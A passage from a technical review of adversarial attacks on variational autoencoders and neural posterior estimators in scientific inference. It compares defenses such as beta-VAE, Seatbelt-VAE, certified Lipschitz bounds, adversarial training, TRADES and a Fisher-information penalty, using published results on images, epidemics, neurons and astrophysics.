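Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in the encoder's output, and ||J|| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. The probability p is the chance that the encoder's own noise leaves the reconstruction of an unaltered image within r. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50% and 1.96 for 97.5%.

With σ_min = 0.1, p = 97.5% and ||J|| = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.39. Doubling the noise doubles this bound if p stays the same, but if the extra noise lowers p to 80%, the bound falls to 0.34. At p = 50% it reaches zero, because the VAE can no longer reconstruct even clean images reliably. Camuto and colleagues estimated margins numerically for five networks and 25 images each, and found that they rose almost linearly with the bound. They also tried penalizing the Jacobian directly, but this made the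 VAE a worse model of its data.

*Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (by Khan and Storkey) asks in which direction an encoder is weakest. Its answer comes from the matrix

G = Jᵀ J + Sᵀ S

where S holds the derivatives of the encoder's standard deviations. As with the Fisher information, the worst small step lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. On digits, clothing and faces, a single step in that direction hardly changed the image but badly damaged the reconstruction. No repeated search was necessary.

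G resembles the Fisher information but leaves out the division by the variance, so it measures how far the code moves in Euclidean distance. Two encoders can have the same G even if one has a posterior standard deviation ten times smaller, and the same step would change that encoder's posterior by a hundred times as many nats.

### Adding noise to the code

The simplest way to make an encoder noisier is to multiply the KL term in its training objective by a factor β greater than 1, which gives the β-VAE. Because that term pulls every code towards the prior, a larger β widens the encoder's distributions and makes them overlap. Camuto and colleagues confirmed that the encoder's variance rises with β, that its Jacobian shrinks, and that the robustness margin grows across the whole MNIST dataset. They also proved what the best possible encoder returns for a given decoder:

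q(z|x) ∝ p(z) p(x|z)^(1/β)

With β = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With β = 10 the encoder gives the evidence a tenth of the weight. In the earlier example of one measurement with noise of standard deviation 0.1, this triples the width of the posterior. Shifting the measurement by 0.1 then moves the posterior by about 0.05 nats, compared with 0.5 for the exact posterior. The network is harder to attack because it discards much of the information in its input. That loss matters to someone who wants a posterior, even when the reconstructions look fine.

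The reconstructions usually don't look fine either. Khan and Storkey trained 50 models with values of β from 0.01 to 10 on each of two datasets. The largest eigenvalue of G fell as β rose, but the images became blurrier. Kuzina and colleagues found a more serious problem on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Attacked codes stayed closer to the clean ones as β increased, but a user would have seen little benefit because the reconstructions of attacked images still resembled the target's more than the original's. The attacks also needed no extra distortion. The average negative log-likelihood of test images rose from 233.9 at β = 1 to 250.6 at β = 10, which means that the model predicted them less well.

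Willetts and colleagues chose a narrower penalty, on the total correlation, which measures how far the hidden variables are from being independent when the encoder's output is averaged over the whole dataset. This penalty also widens the codes, but it harms the reconstructions less than a penalty on the whole KL term. Attacks on three image datasets became harder as the penalty grew, though in many cases too large a penalty reversed the benefit.

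To recover image quality, Seatbelt-VAE applies the penalty to a VAE with several layers of hidden variables, and its decoder reads every layer. In the simplest layered design, the decoder reads only the bottom layer, so an attacker can ignore the rest. Adding the penalty to that design did not give the same protection.

In the paper's main illustration, the attacker starts with a photo of the actor Hugh Jackman and tries to make the model reconstruct it as the editor Anna Wintour. The standard VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour. The single-layer VAE with the penalty produced neither face, while Seatbelt-VAE still produced Jackman. At the strongest penalties, the KL divergence left between the attacked and target codes was about ten million times larger than without the penalty. The target's negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly the attacked code explains the target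 image, only doubled, but it is the better guide to what a user would see.

Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the VAE's codes and then attacked the VAE. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy before and after the attack. CIFAR10 is a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
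| Standard VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| Total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

On SVHN, Seatbelt-VAE did better with and without an attack. On CIFAR10, its accuracy was nine points lower without an attack but 23 points higher under attack.

These results call for some caution. Willetts and colleagues observed that the search against Seatbelt-VAE never moved far from the original image and took this as a sign of robustness, but the same thing would happen if the search got stuck for lack of a useful gradient. Kuzina and colleagues later broke a different layered VAE by choosing which layers to attack. This shows that layers alone are not a defense, but it does not refute the Seatbelt result, because the model they attacked had no total-correlation penalty.

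### Training on perturbed and generated images

Another approach keeps the objective's balance unchanged and gives the encoder more inputs to learn from. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) observe that a VAE's objective constrains the encoder only at the training images. The encoder can fail even on images that its own decoder produces. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a digit, the image drifted into something else.

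Their remedy adds a second pass through the network:

1. Encode a training image and draw a code z.
2. Decode z into a new image.
3. Encode the new image and penalize the encoder if the resulting distribution is not concentrated near z.

The autoencoding VAE adds a training step that resembles the training of a neural posterior estimator, which also learns from simulated data whose true parameters are known. Unlike a large β, this step pushes the encoder towards the exact posterior, since an accurate posterior for a decoded image should concentrate on codes that could have produced it.

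Cemgil and colleagues compared it with their earlier smooth encoder, a method that attacks the encoder during training and trains it to give similar codes to the original and attacked images. To test both, they froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its mean, and let an attacker change every pixel by up to ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The results below are for recognizing coloured MNIST digits. Time is relative to a standard VAE. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

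| Training method | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | Time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1× | 12.44 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at ε = 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4× | 13.01 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at ε = 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4× | 11.72 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5× | 15.46 |
| Standard VAE, then extra training on its own samples | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5× | 12.44 |

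The smooth encoder was very robust up to the perturbation size used in its training, but its robustness collapsed beyond that size. The autoencoding VAE was trained without attacks, and its robustness declined more gradually. Its reconstruction error rose by only 0.2%, but its FID was about a quarter worse than the standard VAE's. The method in the last row is useful for anyone who already has a trained VAE, because the extra training doesn't require the original data and leaves the decoder unchanged.

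The results on faces were much more mixed. With ε = 0.1, the autoencoding VAE kept 85% accuracy at detecting baldness and 92% at detecting moustaches, but only 4% for smiling and 7% for lipstick. Few of the faces are bald or have a moustache, so a classifier that always answered "no" would score highly on those two tasks, even under attack. Smiles and lipstick are common, so they are the better test. All these figures use only the encoder's mean, so they don't show whether its uncertainty estimates remain reliable under attack.

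Khan and Storkey tried to fill the gaps between codes by blending images. Their method, adapted from mixup, takes a weighted average of two training images and trains the encoder to return the same weighted average of their codes. The decoder learns the reverse. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the largest eigenvalue of G with little visible loss in the reconstructions. They note that the method doesn't guarantee every gap gets filled. There is also no reason to expect the exact posterior for a blend of two digits to lie halfway between their posteriors, so the method makes the encoder smoother by training it on codes that may be wrong.

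### Training on random noise

Adding random noise to the encoder's input takes less computation than running attacks during training. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) did this in *Amortized Inference Regularization* to improve accuracy on new data. Their encoder receives a noisy image and is trained to match the posterior for the clean image. They showed that an encoder with unlimited capacity would then return a weighted average of the posterior parameters for all the training images, with more weight on the images closest to the input. More noise spreads the weight over more images and makes the encoder smoother. Its rate of change is at most of the order of 1/σ², where σ is the size of the noise.

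In the two-input example from the previous section, the network had learned a harmful coefficient of 10 on an input that hardly varied, which added only 0.005 nats to the training loss. If that input carried noise of standard deviation 0.1 during training, the coefficient would add about 50 nats, and training would remove it. Noise thus makes flaws that barely affect the ordinary training loss raise it substantially, but it can also make images that need different answers hard to tell apart.

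Shu and colleagues found that the benefit could outweigh this risk on small datasets. They measured the average gap between the encoder's output and the exact posterior on test images, which reflects inference quality more directly than any of the attack scores above. When they gave equal weight to noisy and clean inputs, the gap fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats on MNIST and from 28.9 to 23.4 on a set of object silhouettes. It rose from 12.0 to 12.6 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, although the VAE overall still modeled the test data better. They got similar improvements by capping the size of the encoder's weights.

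*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) later reported less encouraging results. Noise of 0.1 to 0.4 helped on MNIST, but larger amounts hurt. On CIFAR10 only the smallest amount helped, by a negligible 0.001 bits per dimension. Training the encoder on images sampled from the model worked better in every test but took more computation. That agrees with Cemgil and colleagues' result, which also came from training on the decoder's own images. Both this comparison and Shu and colleagues' figures are for ordinary test images, so they support the idea that a smoother encoder can be more accurate but are only indirect evidence about attacks.

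### Certified limits

The evidence for all of the defenses so far is that attacks on them failed, but a better attack may succeed. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* that better attacks have repeatedly broken defenses for classifiers. They instead build VAEs whose robustness they can prove.

Their method limits the Lipschitz constant of each network, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Let a be the constant for the decoder and b the one for the encoder's mean. They also fix the encoder's standard deviations in advance, as a vector of length s. For any image and any perturbation shorter than

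R = √((1 − c)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b

the clean and attacked reconstructions then lie within r of each other with probability at least c. Everything in the formula is known before training, so a designer can choose the guarantee first and train the VAE to fit it. In a demonstration with perturbations of length up to 3, the maximum damage attack wrecked a standard VAE's reconstructions but not those of a constrained one.

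The guarantee can be much weaker than the performance in such a demonstration. With a = b = 5, r = 4, s = 0.1 and c = 50%, the formula certifies perturbations only up to a length of 0.11. Barrett and colleagues have a second bound that is sometimes better, but neither can certify more than r/(ab). Lowering a and b raises that limit but also restricts what the VAE can do. If ab is less than 1, the outputs for any two images must be closer together than the images themselves, so the VAE can't reproduce their differences faithfully.

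For inference, a more basic limitation is that the certificate covers the reconstruction, not the posterior. If the VAE in this example has five hidden variables with equal standard deviations, each standard deviation is about 0.045, and a perturbation of the certified length could still move the encoder's mean by 0.53. In a single variable, that shift is about 12 standard deviations, or 70 nats. Reducing the encoder's noise makes the same shift larger in nats, yet it improves the certificate, because s enters the formula with a minus sign. Camuto and colleagues' margin instead increases with encoder noise. A certificate for the posterior would have to limit the shift relative to the encoder's standard deviations. Even then it would guarantee only that the answer stays similar, not that it is correct, since an encoder that ignores its input and always returns the prior is perfectly stable.

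### Autoencoders inside image generators

Many current image generators, including Stable Diffusion, operate mostly on the codes of a separately trained autoencoder, because a code is much smaller than an image. An attack on the encoder therefore also changes the generator's input when someone asks it to edit a picture. Designers of such autoencoders typically give the KL term a tiny weight β, around one millionth, to keep the reconstructions sharp. Camuto and colleagues' analysis implies that such a small β should leave the encoder with very little noise and make it easier to attack.

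These systems use the code as a compact copy of the picture, and the spread of q(z|x) barely affects the result. Successful attacks on them show that a learned encoder can be fragile at large scale, but they are much weaker evidence about networks that scientists train to report uncertainty, where the width of the posterior matters as much as its centre.

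## How small a change breaks a neural posterior estimator?

Gloeckler and colleagues ran the first attack experiments on neural posterior estimators. They set up six inference tasks, trained networks on 100,000 simulations of each, and attacked 10,000 simulated observations that the networks had not seen. They avoided the field's usual benchmarks because they wanted each observation to contain more numbers, which might make it easier to attack.

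### The tasks and the size of the perturbations

The perturbation size, ε, ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. Since ε limits the total length of the perturbation, the change to each value also depends on how many values there are. For a perturbation of ε = 1 spread evenly over the observation, the table compares the change to each value with the noise the simulator adds to that value.

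| Task | What the network infers | Observation | Change per value at ε = 1 | Noise per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 10 numbers | 10 noisy measurements | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Predator and prey (Lotka–Volterra) | 4 rates of growth, hunting and death | Both populations at 50 times | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Handwritten digit | 3 hidden numbers | 784 pixels | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 7 biophysical parameters | 200 voltage readings | 1.3 mV | 0.1 mV |
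| Epidemic (SIR) | Rates of infection and recovery | Infections at 50 times | 0.042 | About 20% of the value |
| Spatial epidemic | Rates of infection and recovery | Test results on a 30 × 30 grid | 0.007 | Varies |

Even at ε = 2, the average change per value is 0.018 for the digits and 0.039 for the two animal populations, both below the noise. In the neuron task, a change of 1.3 millivolts is hard to see on a plot because a voltage spike is tens of millivolts high, but the change is 13 times the simulator's noise. A perturbation can therefore look negligible to a scientist and still be nearly impossible under the assumed model.

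### Attacks compared with random noise

The main results come from masked autoregressive flows, a kind of normalizing flow that models the parameters one at a time, each conditional on the ones before it. The flows were small, with three transformations that each used a network with two layers of 100 units. For the three tasks with the longest observations, another network first compressed the data to 50 numbers.

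Gloeckler and colleagues compared each attack with a random perturbation of the same length added to the same observation. The attack moved the posterior further on every task and at every length. The gap was several orders of magnitude on every task except the linear Gaussian one.

Part of that gap would exist even with a perfect network. For small perturbations, the divergence in the worst direction is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of I, the Fisher information with respect to the input, while the average divergence over random directions is proportional to the average eigenvalue. In the digit task, the exact posterior covers three hidden numbers and should be almost Gaussian. If its width is also nearly constant, at most three of the 784 eigenvalues of I are above zero. The worst perturbation then causes between 261 (784 divided by 3) and 784 times as much divergence as the average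 random one, so exact inference would also show a gap of two orders of magnitude on this task. On the linear task, the ratio can't exceed 10, which helps to explain why the gap was small there.

The gap is harder to dismiss on the epidemic task. Each observation has 50 values, so by the same argument, the ratio can be at most 50 as long as the approximation holds. The measured ratio was much larger, so the attacks must have reached inputs where the network's output changes abruptly.

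The absolute damage also varied widely between tasks. At ε = 2, the average divergence was in the thousands of nats for the epidemic task but around one nat or less for the spatial epidemic task, where a successful attack changed the estimated posterior only modestly.

Coverage also fell, and under stronger attacks the posteriors became overconfident around wrong parameter values. Random noise had a much weaker effect. But in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) found that standard estimators were overconfident even on ordinary simulated data in two of their four benchmark tasks, one of which was a version of the predator-prey model. The problem was worst with few training simulations but did not disappear with more. Gloeckler and colleagues plotted coverage on clean data as a baseline beside the attacked results,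 so the further drop can be attributed to the perturbations.

### One spike becomes two

In the neuron task, the simulator takes seven parameters of a nerve cell and returns its voltage over time. In one example, the recording contains a single spike. Given the clean recording, the network returns a posterior around the true parameters, and simulations from that posterior reproduce the recording.

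The attacker then adds a perturbation barely visible on the plot. The altered recording still has one spike, in the same place, but the network's posterior moves to a different region of parameter space. When Gloeckler and colleagues ran the simulator on parameters from that region, the simulated cells fired twice. A scientist would get no warning from the posterior alone, but would see at once that something was wrong after simulating from it.

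Because the perturbation is large compared with the simulator's noise, one might suspect that the exact posterior also goes astray here. A rough calculation suggests that it doesn't. Suppose that the noise of 0.1 mV is the only randomness in the simulator. A perturbation of ε = 2, the largest in the study, then lowers the log-likelihood of the original parameters by at most about 72,000 nats. That is a terrible fit, but two spikes fit worse. If a simulated spike appears where the recording has none, and just one reading is off by 50 mV, the cost is

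50² / (2 × 0.1²) = 125,000 nats

The prior is uniform and favours neither answer, so the original parameters would still be far more probable under Bayes' rule, and the two-spike posterior is the network's error.

### Was it the network or the data?

The other benchmark examples failed in the same way. Simulations from the attacked posteriors matched neither the clean observation nor the altered one.

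The comparison with MCMC is more direct. For the digits, the epidemic and the predator-prey model, Gloeckler and colleagues started 100 chains from the prior, trained a flow on the results, and used that flow to propose moves for a final round of sampling. On the digit task, the exact posterior barely moved, while the network's estimate ended up far from it. They reported similar behavior on the predator-prey task. These two tasks are the clearest evidence against the networks, since the changes to the input were also smaller than the noise. They made no such comparison for the neuron task, where the argument depends on the simulated spikes.

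Gloeckler and colleagues also argued that the vulnerable regions on the epidemic task differed between types of network. If the attacks mainly exploited the simulator, networks trained on the same simulations should all be weak in the same places. The differences therefore support their view that the attacks exploit the particular network, but only indirectly. A stronger test would be to give one network the inputs crafted against another and see whether it also fails. They reported no such test, which would also have shown how well an attacker could do with a substitute network.

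The epidemic task is the main counterevidence. The simulator can't produce the second rise in infections that appeared in one attacked example, and the exact posterior also moved a long way on this task. Some of the thousands of nats measured there, the most dramatic result in the benchmark, therefore reflect a reasonable response to very strange data rather than network error, although the network's answers were also often far from the exact ones.

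Such data often lead to overconfident or misleading posteriors even without an attacker, according to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026). *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), a review, calls a method robust if small deviations from the assumed model change the inference only slightly. By that definition, exact inference on the epidemic task is not robust either. Gloeckler and colleagues describe their attacks as a worst case of what minor deviations in the data can do. That seems right, as long as "worst case" covers both large changes in the exact posterior and errors in the network's estimate of those changes.

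### Other networks and other objectives

A flexible network can represent more complicated posteriors, and one might expect it to offer an attacker more to exploit. Gloeckler and colleagues compared five types:

- Gaussians with independent parameters
- Gaussians with correlated parameters
- mixtures of Gaussians
- masked autoregressive flows
- neural spline flows

The networks were similarly robust in how far the posterior moved and how much coverage it lost, with a few exceptions when training data were scarce. More flexible networks were not consistently easier to attack.

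The comparison is slightly unfair to the simple networks, because the attacker has an exact formula for the KL divergence between Gaussians but only a noisy estimate for flows. That noise may weaken the attack, so the flows could be more vulnerable than the results suggest. The results do show that a simple Gaussian output does not make a network safe, since the weakness can lie in how the network processes the data, before it computes the shape of the posterior.

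Swapping the clean and attacked posteriors in the attacker's KL divergence objective gave no clear advantage. The two versions are nearly equal for small changes, so they differ noticeably only at larger ε, where optimizing each one yields the attacks that are worst by that measure.

Gloeckler and colleagues also tried an attack based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions using samples from each and a function that scores how similar two samples are. An attacker can use it even when the network provides only samples, without a density. The MMD attack did about as much damage as the KL attacks on some tasks but was much weaker on the epidemic and predator-prey tasks. On the epidemic task, its damage levelled off as ε grew, while the damage from the KL attacks grew rapidly. The similarity function is probably the reason. If it counts only very close samples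 as similar, the score hardly changes once the two posteriors have separated, and the attacker has no gradient to follow. A defender who tested only with MMD could easily conclude that the network was safe when it wasn't.

The last objective lowered the density at the true parameters and, as expected, badly hurt coverage. But an attack can also meet this objective while leaving the density high at other parameters that explain the data equally well.

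### A circuit in the crab's stomach

The benchmark tasks have at most ten parameters. To test whether a serious scientific model with more training data would behave better, Gloeckler and colleagues attacked a network trained on a simulator of the pyloric network, a small circuit of neurons that controls part of the stomach of the crab *Cancer borealis*. The model has 31 parameters, eight membrane conductances for each of three neurons and one parameter for each of seven synapses.

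Of 8 million simulations, 750,000 remained for training after those with physiologically implausible activity were discarded. Each observation had three voltage traces, with 800 readings per trace. A separate convolutional network extracted features from each trace, and another network reduced these features to 100 numbers for the flow.

On clean data, simulations from the network's posterior closely matched the observed traces. After an attack, they no longer matched closely, and across 10,000 test simulations the posterior shifted strongly and became overconfident. A network trained with a penalty on its sensitivity was much more robust to attack.

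So the weakness is not limited to toy problems. But this experiment is only limited evidence about existing work on the crab. The attacked traces came from the simulator, not from a living animal. Earlier studies of this circuit also trained their networks on summary statistics hand-designed by experts, rather than on raw traces, using 9 million and 18 million simulations. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that experts can design such statistics to withstand particular perturbations. An attacker would have to alter the recording in a way that changes the statistics, which might be harder or might just require a different perturbation.

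### Attacks on networks in astrophysics

Cosmologists had found the same weakness a year earlier. In *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, Horowitz and Melchior (2022) trained a network to take simulated maps of dark matter and infer the density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps. They used 10,000 coarse simulations, and the network output a single Gaussian. Their attack took ten steps of 0.01 per pixel.

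In the main example, the inferred values moved by about two standard deviations, which could be mistaken for a discovery in a real survey. The mean KL divergence over the test set was 1.05 nats, equivalent to a combined shift of about 1.4 standard deviations if the posterior widths stay the same. But the power spectrum, the standard summary of how matter clumps at different scales, changed by less than 0.1%.

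Horowitz and Melchior then tested an error that could occur by accident. It depended smoothly on the density at each point, as an error from a badly calibrated detector might, and was scaled to the same overall size as the attack. The mean divergence was 0.98 nats, almost as high as under the attack. This is arguably more worrying than the attack, since every instrument has errors but few people have a motive to tamper with cosmological data. However, they chose the form of the error by hand to have a large effect, so the result shows that an error of this kind can be harmful, not that a typical one would be.

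The stable power spectrum also doesn't prove that the network was wrong. These networks are appealing because they use information in the map that the power spectrum misses, so an exact posterior based on the whole map could have moved too. Horowitz and Melchior had no exact posterior to compare with.

Yang, Zhu and Zhang (2024), in *Adaptive Epsilon Adversarial Training for Robust Gravitational Wave Parameter Estimation Using Normalizing Flows*, trained a normalizing flow on 50,000 simulated gravitational-wave signals from merging black holes. Their attack shifts each of a signal's 2,048 values by the same amount in a single step, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With a shift of 0.2 per value, the undefended network's loss rose from 4.0 to more than 12.0. An increase of 8 means the density at the true parameters fell by a factor of about 3,000 on a typical signal.

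That 0.2 applies to each value separately and amounts to a perturbation of length 9 over 2,048 values, so it is not comparable with Gloeckler and colleagues' ε. Yang and colleagues also did not report the effect of random noise of the same size, so their result is weaker evidence of how much the perturbation's direction mattered. Gravitational-wave estimators also differ in fragility, since another group that attacked one in 2022 found it considerably more resistant.

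### Methods and attackers left untested

Gloeckler and colleagues tested only networks that output the posterior directly. Two related methods also train a network on simulations, but the network learns a different function. Neural likelihood estimation learns the probability of the data given the parameters, and neural ratio estimation learns how much more probable the data are under given parameters than on average. For each new observation, MCMC then samples the posterior using the learned function in place of the true likelihood. MCMC does not correct errors in that function, so if a perturbation makes it badly wrong, the samples will come from the wrong posterior. Gloeckler and colleagues left to future work how easily an attacker could achieve this, along with attacks on amortized variational inference beyond the existing work on VAEs.

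They also gave the attacker full access to the network's weights, as did Horowitz and Melchior, and Yang and colleagues, in their gradient attacks. None of these experiments tested an attacker who could see only the network's outputs. The closest evidence is Horowitz and Melchior's detector error. Only three numbers define it, so someone who could query the network might find harmful values by trial and error, without computing a gradient.

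## What does penalizing a posterior's sensitivity buy, and what does it cost?

Gloeckler and colleagues compared three ways of training a neural posterior estimator to withstand attacks. Two come from research on image classifiers and attack the network throughout its training, which takes a long time. They designed the third to require less computation. It penalizes the network directly for being sensitive to its input. All three can make the posterior less accurate on unaltered data.

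### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues developed for classifiers, replaces each training observation with the worst one nearby. For a posterior estimator, the loss becomes

average over (θ, x) of [ maximum of −log q(θ|x+δ) over ||δ|| ≤ ε ]

For each simulated pair of parameters and data, the algorithm searches for the perturbation of the data that most lowers the posterior density at those parameters. It then adjusts the network to raise that density. Gloeckler and colleagues used 20 steps of projected gradient descent for each search and limited the perturbation size to ε = 0.1 on the linear Gaussian task and 1.0 on the other tasks.

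A network trained this way no longer learns the posterior of the original model. Its training pairs come from a longer process, in which the prior supplies θ, the simulator turns θ into x, and the attacker turns x into an altered observation x̃. The loss is lowest when q is the posterior for that whole process:

p̃(θ|x̃) ∝ p(θ) ∫ p(x̃|x,θ) p(x|θ) dx

The factor p(x̃|x,θ) describes the attack, and the integral runs over all the original observations that the attacker could have turned into x̃. The network therefore treats every observation as tampered with, even when it is clean.

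In the earlier example of one measurement with noise of standard deviation 0.1, an attacker who knows θ and may move the measurement by 0.1 will always push it further from θ. The typical distance between them then grows from 0.1 to about 0.19. A network that outputs Gaussians learns to return a posterior of about that width, nearly twice the correct width for untouched data. Part of this widening is unnecessary, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the true parameters. The formula also treats the attacker's behavior as fixed, although in practice the attacks change as the network trains.

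Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, include the attacker explicitly in a Bayesian prediction model, with a probability distribution over possible attacks. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the model assumes a single attack and a single setting of the network's weights. In their experiments, training against a distribution of attacks could also protect a model against kinds of attack that were not used in training. Their models predicted labels rather than simulator parameters, so the result suggests an improvement for posterior estimators but doesn't establish one.

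### Training for a stable answer

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss on clean data and adds a penalty for changing the answer under attack:

average of [ −log q(θ|x) + β KL(q(θ|x) || q(θ|x̃)) ]

The first term pulls the network's output towards the correct posterior for x. The second pulls its posteriors for x and x̃ together, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike the adversarial training loss, the second term does not use the true parameters, so it penalizes a justified change in the posterior as heavily as an erroneous one.

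Both methods require a new attack on every simulation in each pass through the training data. With 100,000 simulations, 300 passes and 20 steps per attack, that could total 600 million attack steps. For a normalizing flow, TRADES must also use random draws to estimate the KL divergence.

### Replacing the attack with a penalty

For small perturbations, no search is necessary, because the worst one of length ε causes a divergence of about ½ λmax ε², where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of I, the Fisher information with respect to the input. Gloeckler and colleagues therefore started from a loss that earlier work on classifiers had used:

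average of [ −log q(θ|x) + β λmax ]

This removes the attack but requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The time needed grows with the cube of the matrix's size, and a 784-pixel image gives a 784 × 784 matrix. For a flow, the matrix is also estimated from a few draws of θ, and the largest eigenvalue of such an estimate tends to be far too high. For example, if all 784 eigenvalues of the true matrix equal 1, an estimate from a single draw has only one eigenvalue above zero, at about 784.

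Their solution was to penalize the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. None of the eigenvalues can be negative, so the trace is never smaller than λmax, and pushing it down limits λmax too. It is also much easier to estimate. If g is the gradient of log q(θ|x) with respect to x, then

trace of I = average of ||g||² over θ drawn from q(θ|x)

The algorithm can average the squared length of the gradient over a few draws without building the matrix. In the example with 784 equal eigenvalues, even an estimate from one draw is right on average.

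To reduce the noise from using so few draws, the algorithm also keeps a running average of the traces' gradient with respect to the network's weights. It can average across training steps because the network changes little from one step to the next. Averaging the gradient requires storing only one number per weight, while averaging the traces would require storing the calculation behind each one. A training step then goes as follows.

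1. Take a batch of simulated pairs and compute the ordinary loss, the average of −log q(θ|x).
2. For each observation in the batch, draw a few values of θ from the network's current posterior.
3. For each draw, compute the gradient of log q(θ|x) with respect to the observation and square its length. Average the results over the draws and the batch.
4. Compute how this average changes with the network's weights, and blend the result into the running average.
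5. Update the weights using the gradient of the ordinary loss plus β times the running average.

The benchmark experiments used five draws per observation and gave the newest gradient a weight of 0.85 in the running average. With so much weight on the newest value, averaging reduces the variance of the error by only about a quarter, if errors at successive steps are independent. Using seven draws instead of five would have about the same effect.

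Gloeckler and colleagues tested these shortcuts on the handwritten-digit task, using a network that outputs a simple Gaussian so that they could calculate the matrix exactly. Training took five hours with the exact largest eigenvalue and less than two minutes with the approximate trace. The two gave similar robustness at small β, but at larger β the trace reduced the divergence under attack more, as one would expect because the trace is always at least as large as the largest eigenvalue.

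### How well the defended networks did

The Fisher penalty, adversarial training and TRADES all greatly reduced how far attacks could move the posterior on the six benchmark tasks, and the penalty did about as well as the other two. They differed mainly in training time. With a masked autoregressive flow and 100,000 simulations, training took on average about 60 seconds without a defense, 250 with the penalty, 770 with adversarial training and 2,790 with TRADES.

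Comparing methods by the divergence between clean and attacked posteriors favors the penalty, because the penalty was designed to reduce that divergence. A network could also do well on this test by ignoring its data. Simulating from the attacked posteriors is more informative. The simulations looked reasonable for networks trained with the penalty, and Gloeckler and colleagues judged that adversarial training and TRADES did not work as well.

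On the epidemic task, the defended network's posterior was too wide, but under attack it moved in a similar way to the exact posterior computed with MCMC. On the digit and predator-prey tasks, the penalty greatly reduced the gap between the network's posterior for attacked data and the exact one. Agreement with MCMC is better evidence of robustness than a small divergence between the network's posteriors for clean and attacked data. A network that ignored its data would also show a small divergence, but it would not have followed the exact posterior on the epidemic task.

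The penalty also worked with only one draw per observation on the 31-parameter model of the crab's pyloric network. The clean and attacked posteriors matched closely, and simulations from both reproduced the voltage traces. The posterior was underconfident even under strong attacks.

Choosing β is difficult in practice. Gloeckler and colleagues picked it by hand for each task, with values ranging from 0.001 for the linear Gaussian task to 100 for the neuron task. The right value depends partly on the units of the data, so a value that works for one simulator is little help in choosing one for another. They also tuned the two rival defenses by hand, and a more thorough search might have changed the ranking.

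### Why ensembles and random noise barely helped

Two common ways of making neural networks more reliable did almost nothing to protect against attacks here. One was to average the posteriors of ten masked autoregressive flows, each trained from a different starting point. This ensemble was about as easy to attack as a single network.

This means that one perturbation can mislead all ten networks at once. If the ten agree on the clean data and an attack leaves just one unchanged, the average still contains a tenth of the original posterior, so the divergence can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats. A single network's divergence was far higher than that on the epidemic task, and for the ensemble's to get as high, every member had to fail on the same input.

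The second method, noise augmentation, added random noise drawn from a ball of radius ε = 1 to the training data. It improved robustness slightly or not at all. This is surprising at first, because the trace measures a network's average sensitivity to random perturbations, so training with random noise should have much the same effect as the penalty.

The noise probably failed because it was too weak. When a network is close to the exact posterior, adding a small amount of noise with variance s² to each input value raises the average loss by about ½ s² times the trace, which is equivalent to a Fisher penalty with β = s²/2. In the digit task, noise of total length ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.009 per pixel, so β is about 0.00004. Gloeckler and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 on this task, which is 250 times as strong. By the same rough calculation, the penalty was at least 50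 times stronger than the noise on every task except the linear Gaussian one, where it was weaker. The experiment therefore shows that this amount of noise is a poor defense, but it doesn't rule out random noise in general.

### The price in accuracy

The Fisher penalty is smallest when the network returns the same posterior for every observation. Among such posteriors, the prior has the lowest ordinary loss, so the network's posterior approaches the prior as β grows. The aim is to find a β large enough to remove the network's errors but small enough to keep most of what it has learned.

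The earlier two-input example shows why this can happen. Its network has learned a harmful coefficient of 10 on x2, an irrelevant and almost constant input. For a linear network with Gaussian output, the penalty has exactly the same effect as adding random noise of variance 2β to every input. The table shows the result for several values of β, with all costs and divergences in nats.

| β | Width of posterior | Divergence when x1 moves by 0.1 | Divergence when x2 moves by 0.1 | Average cost on clean data |
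|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 | Almost 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | Almost 0 | 1.0 |
| Very large | 1.0 (the prior) | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |

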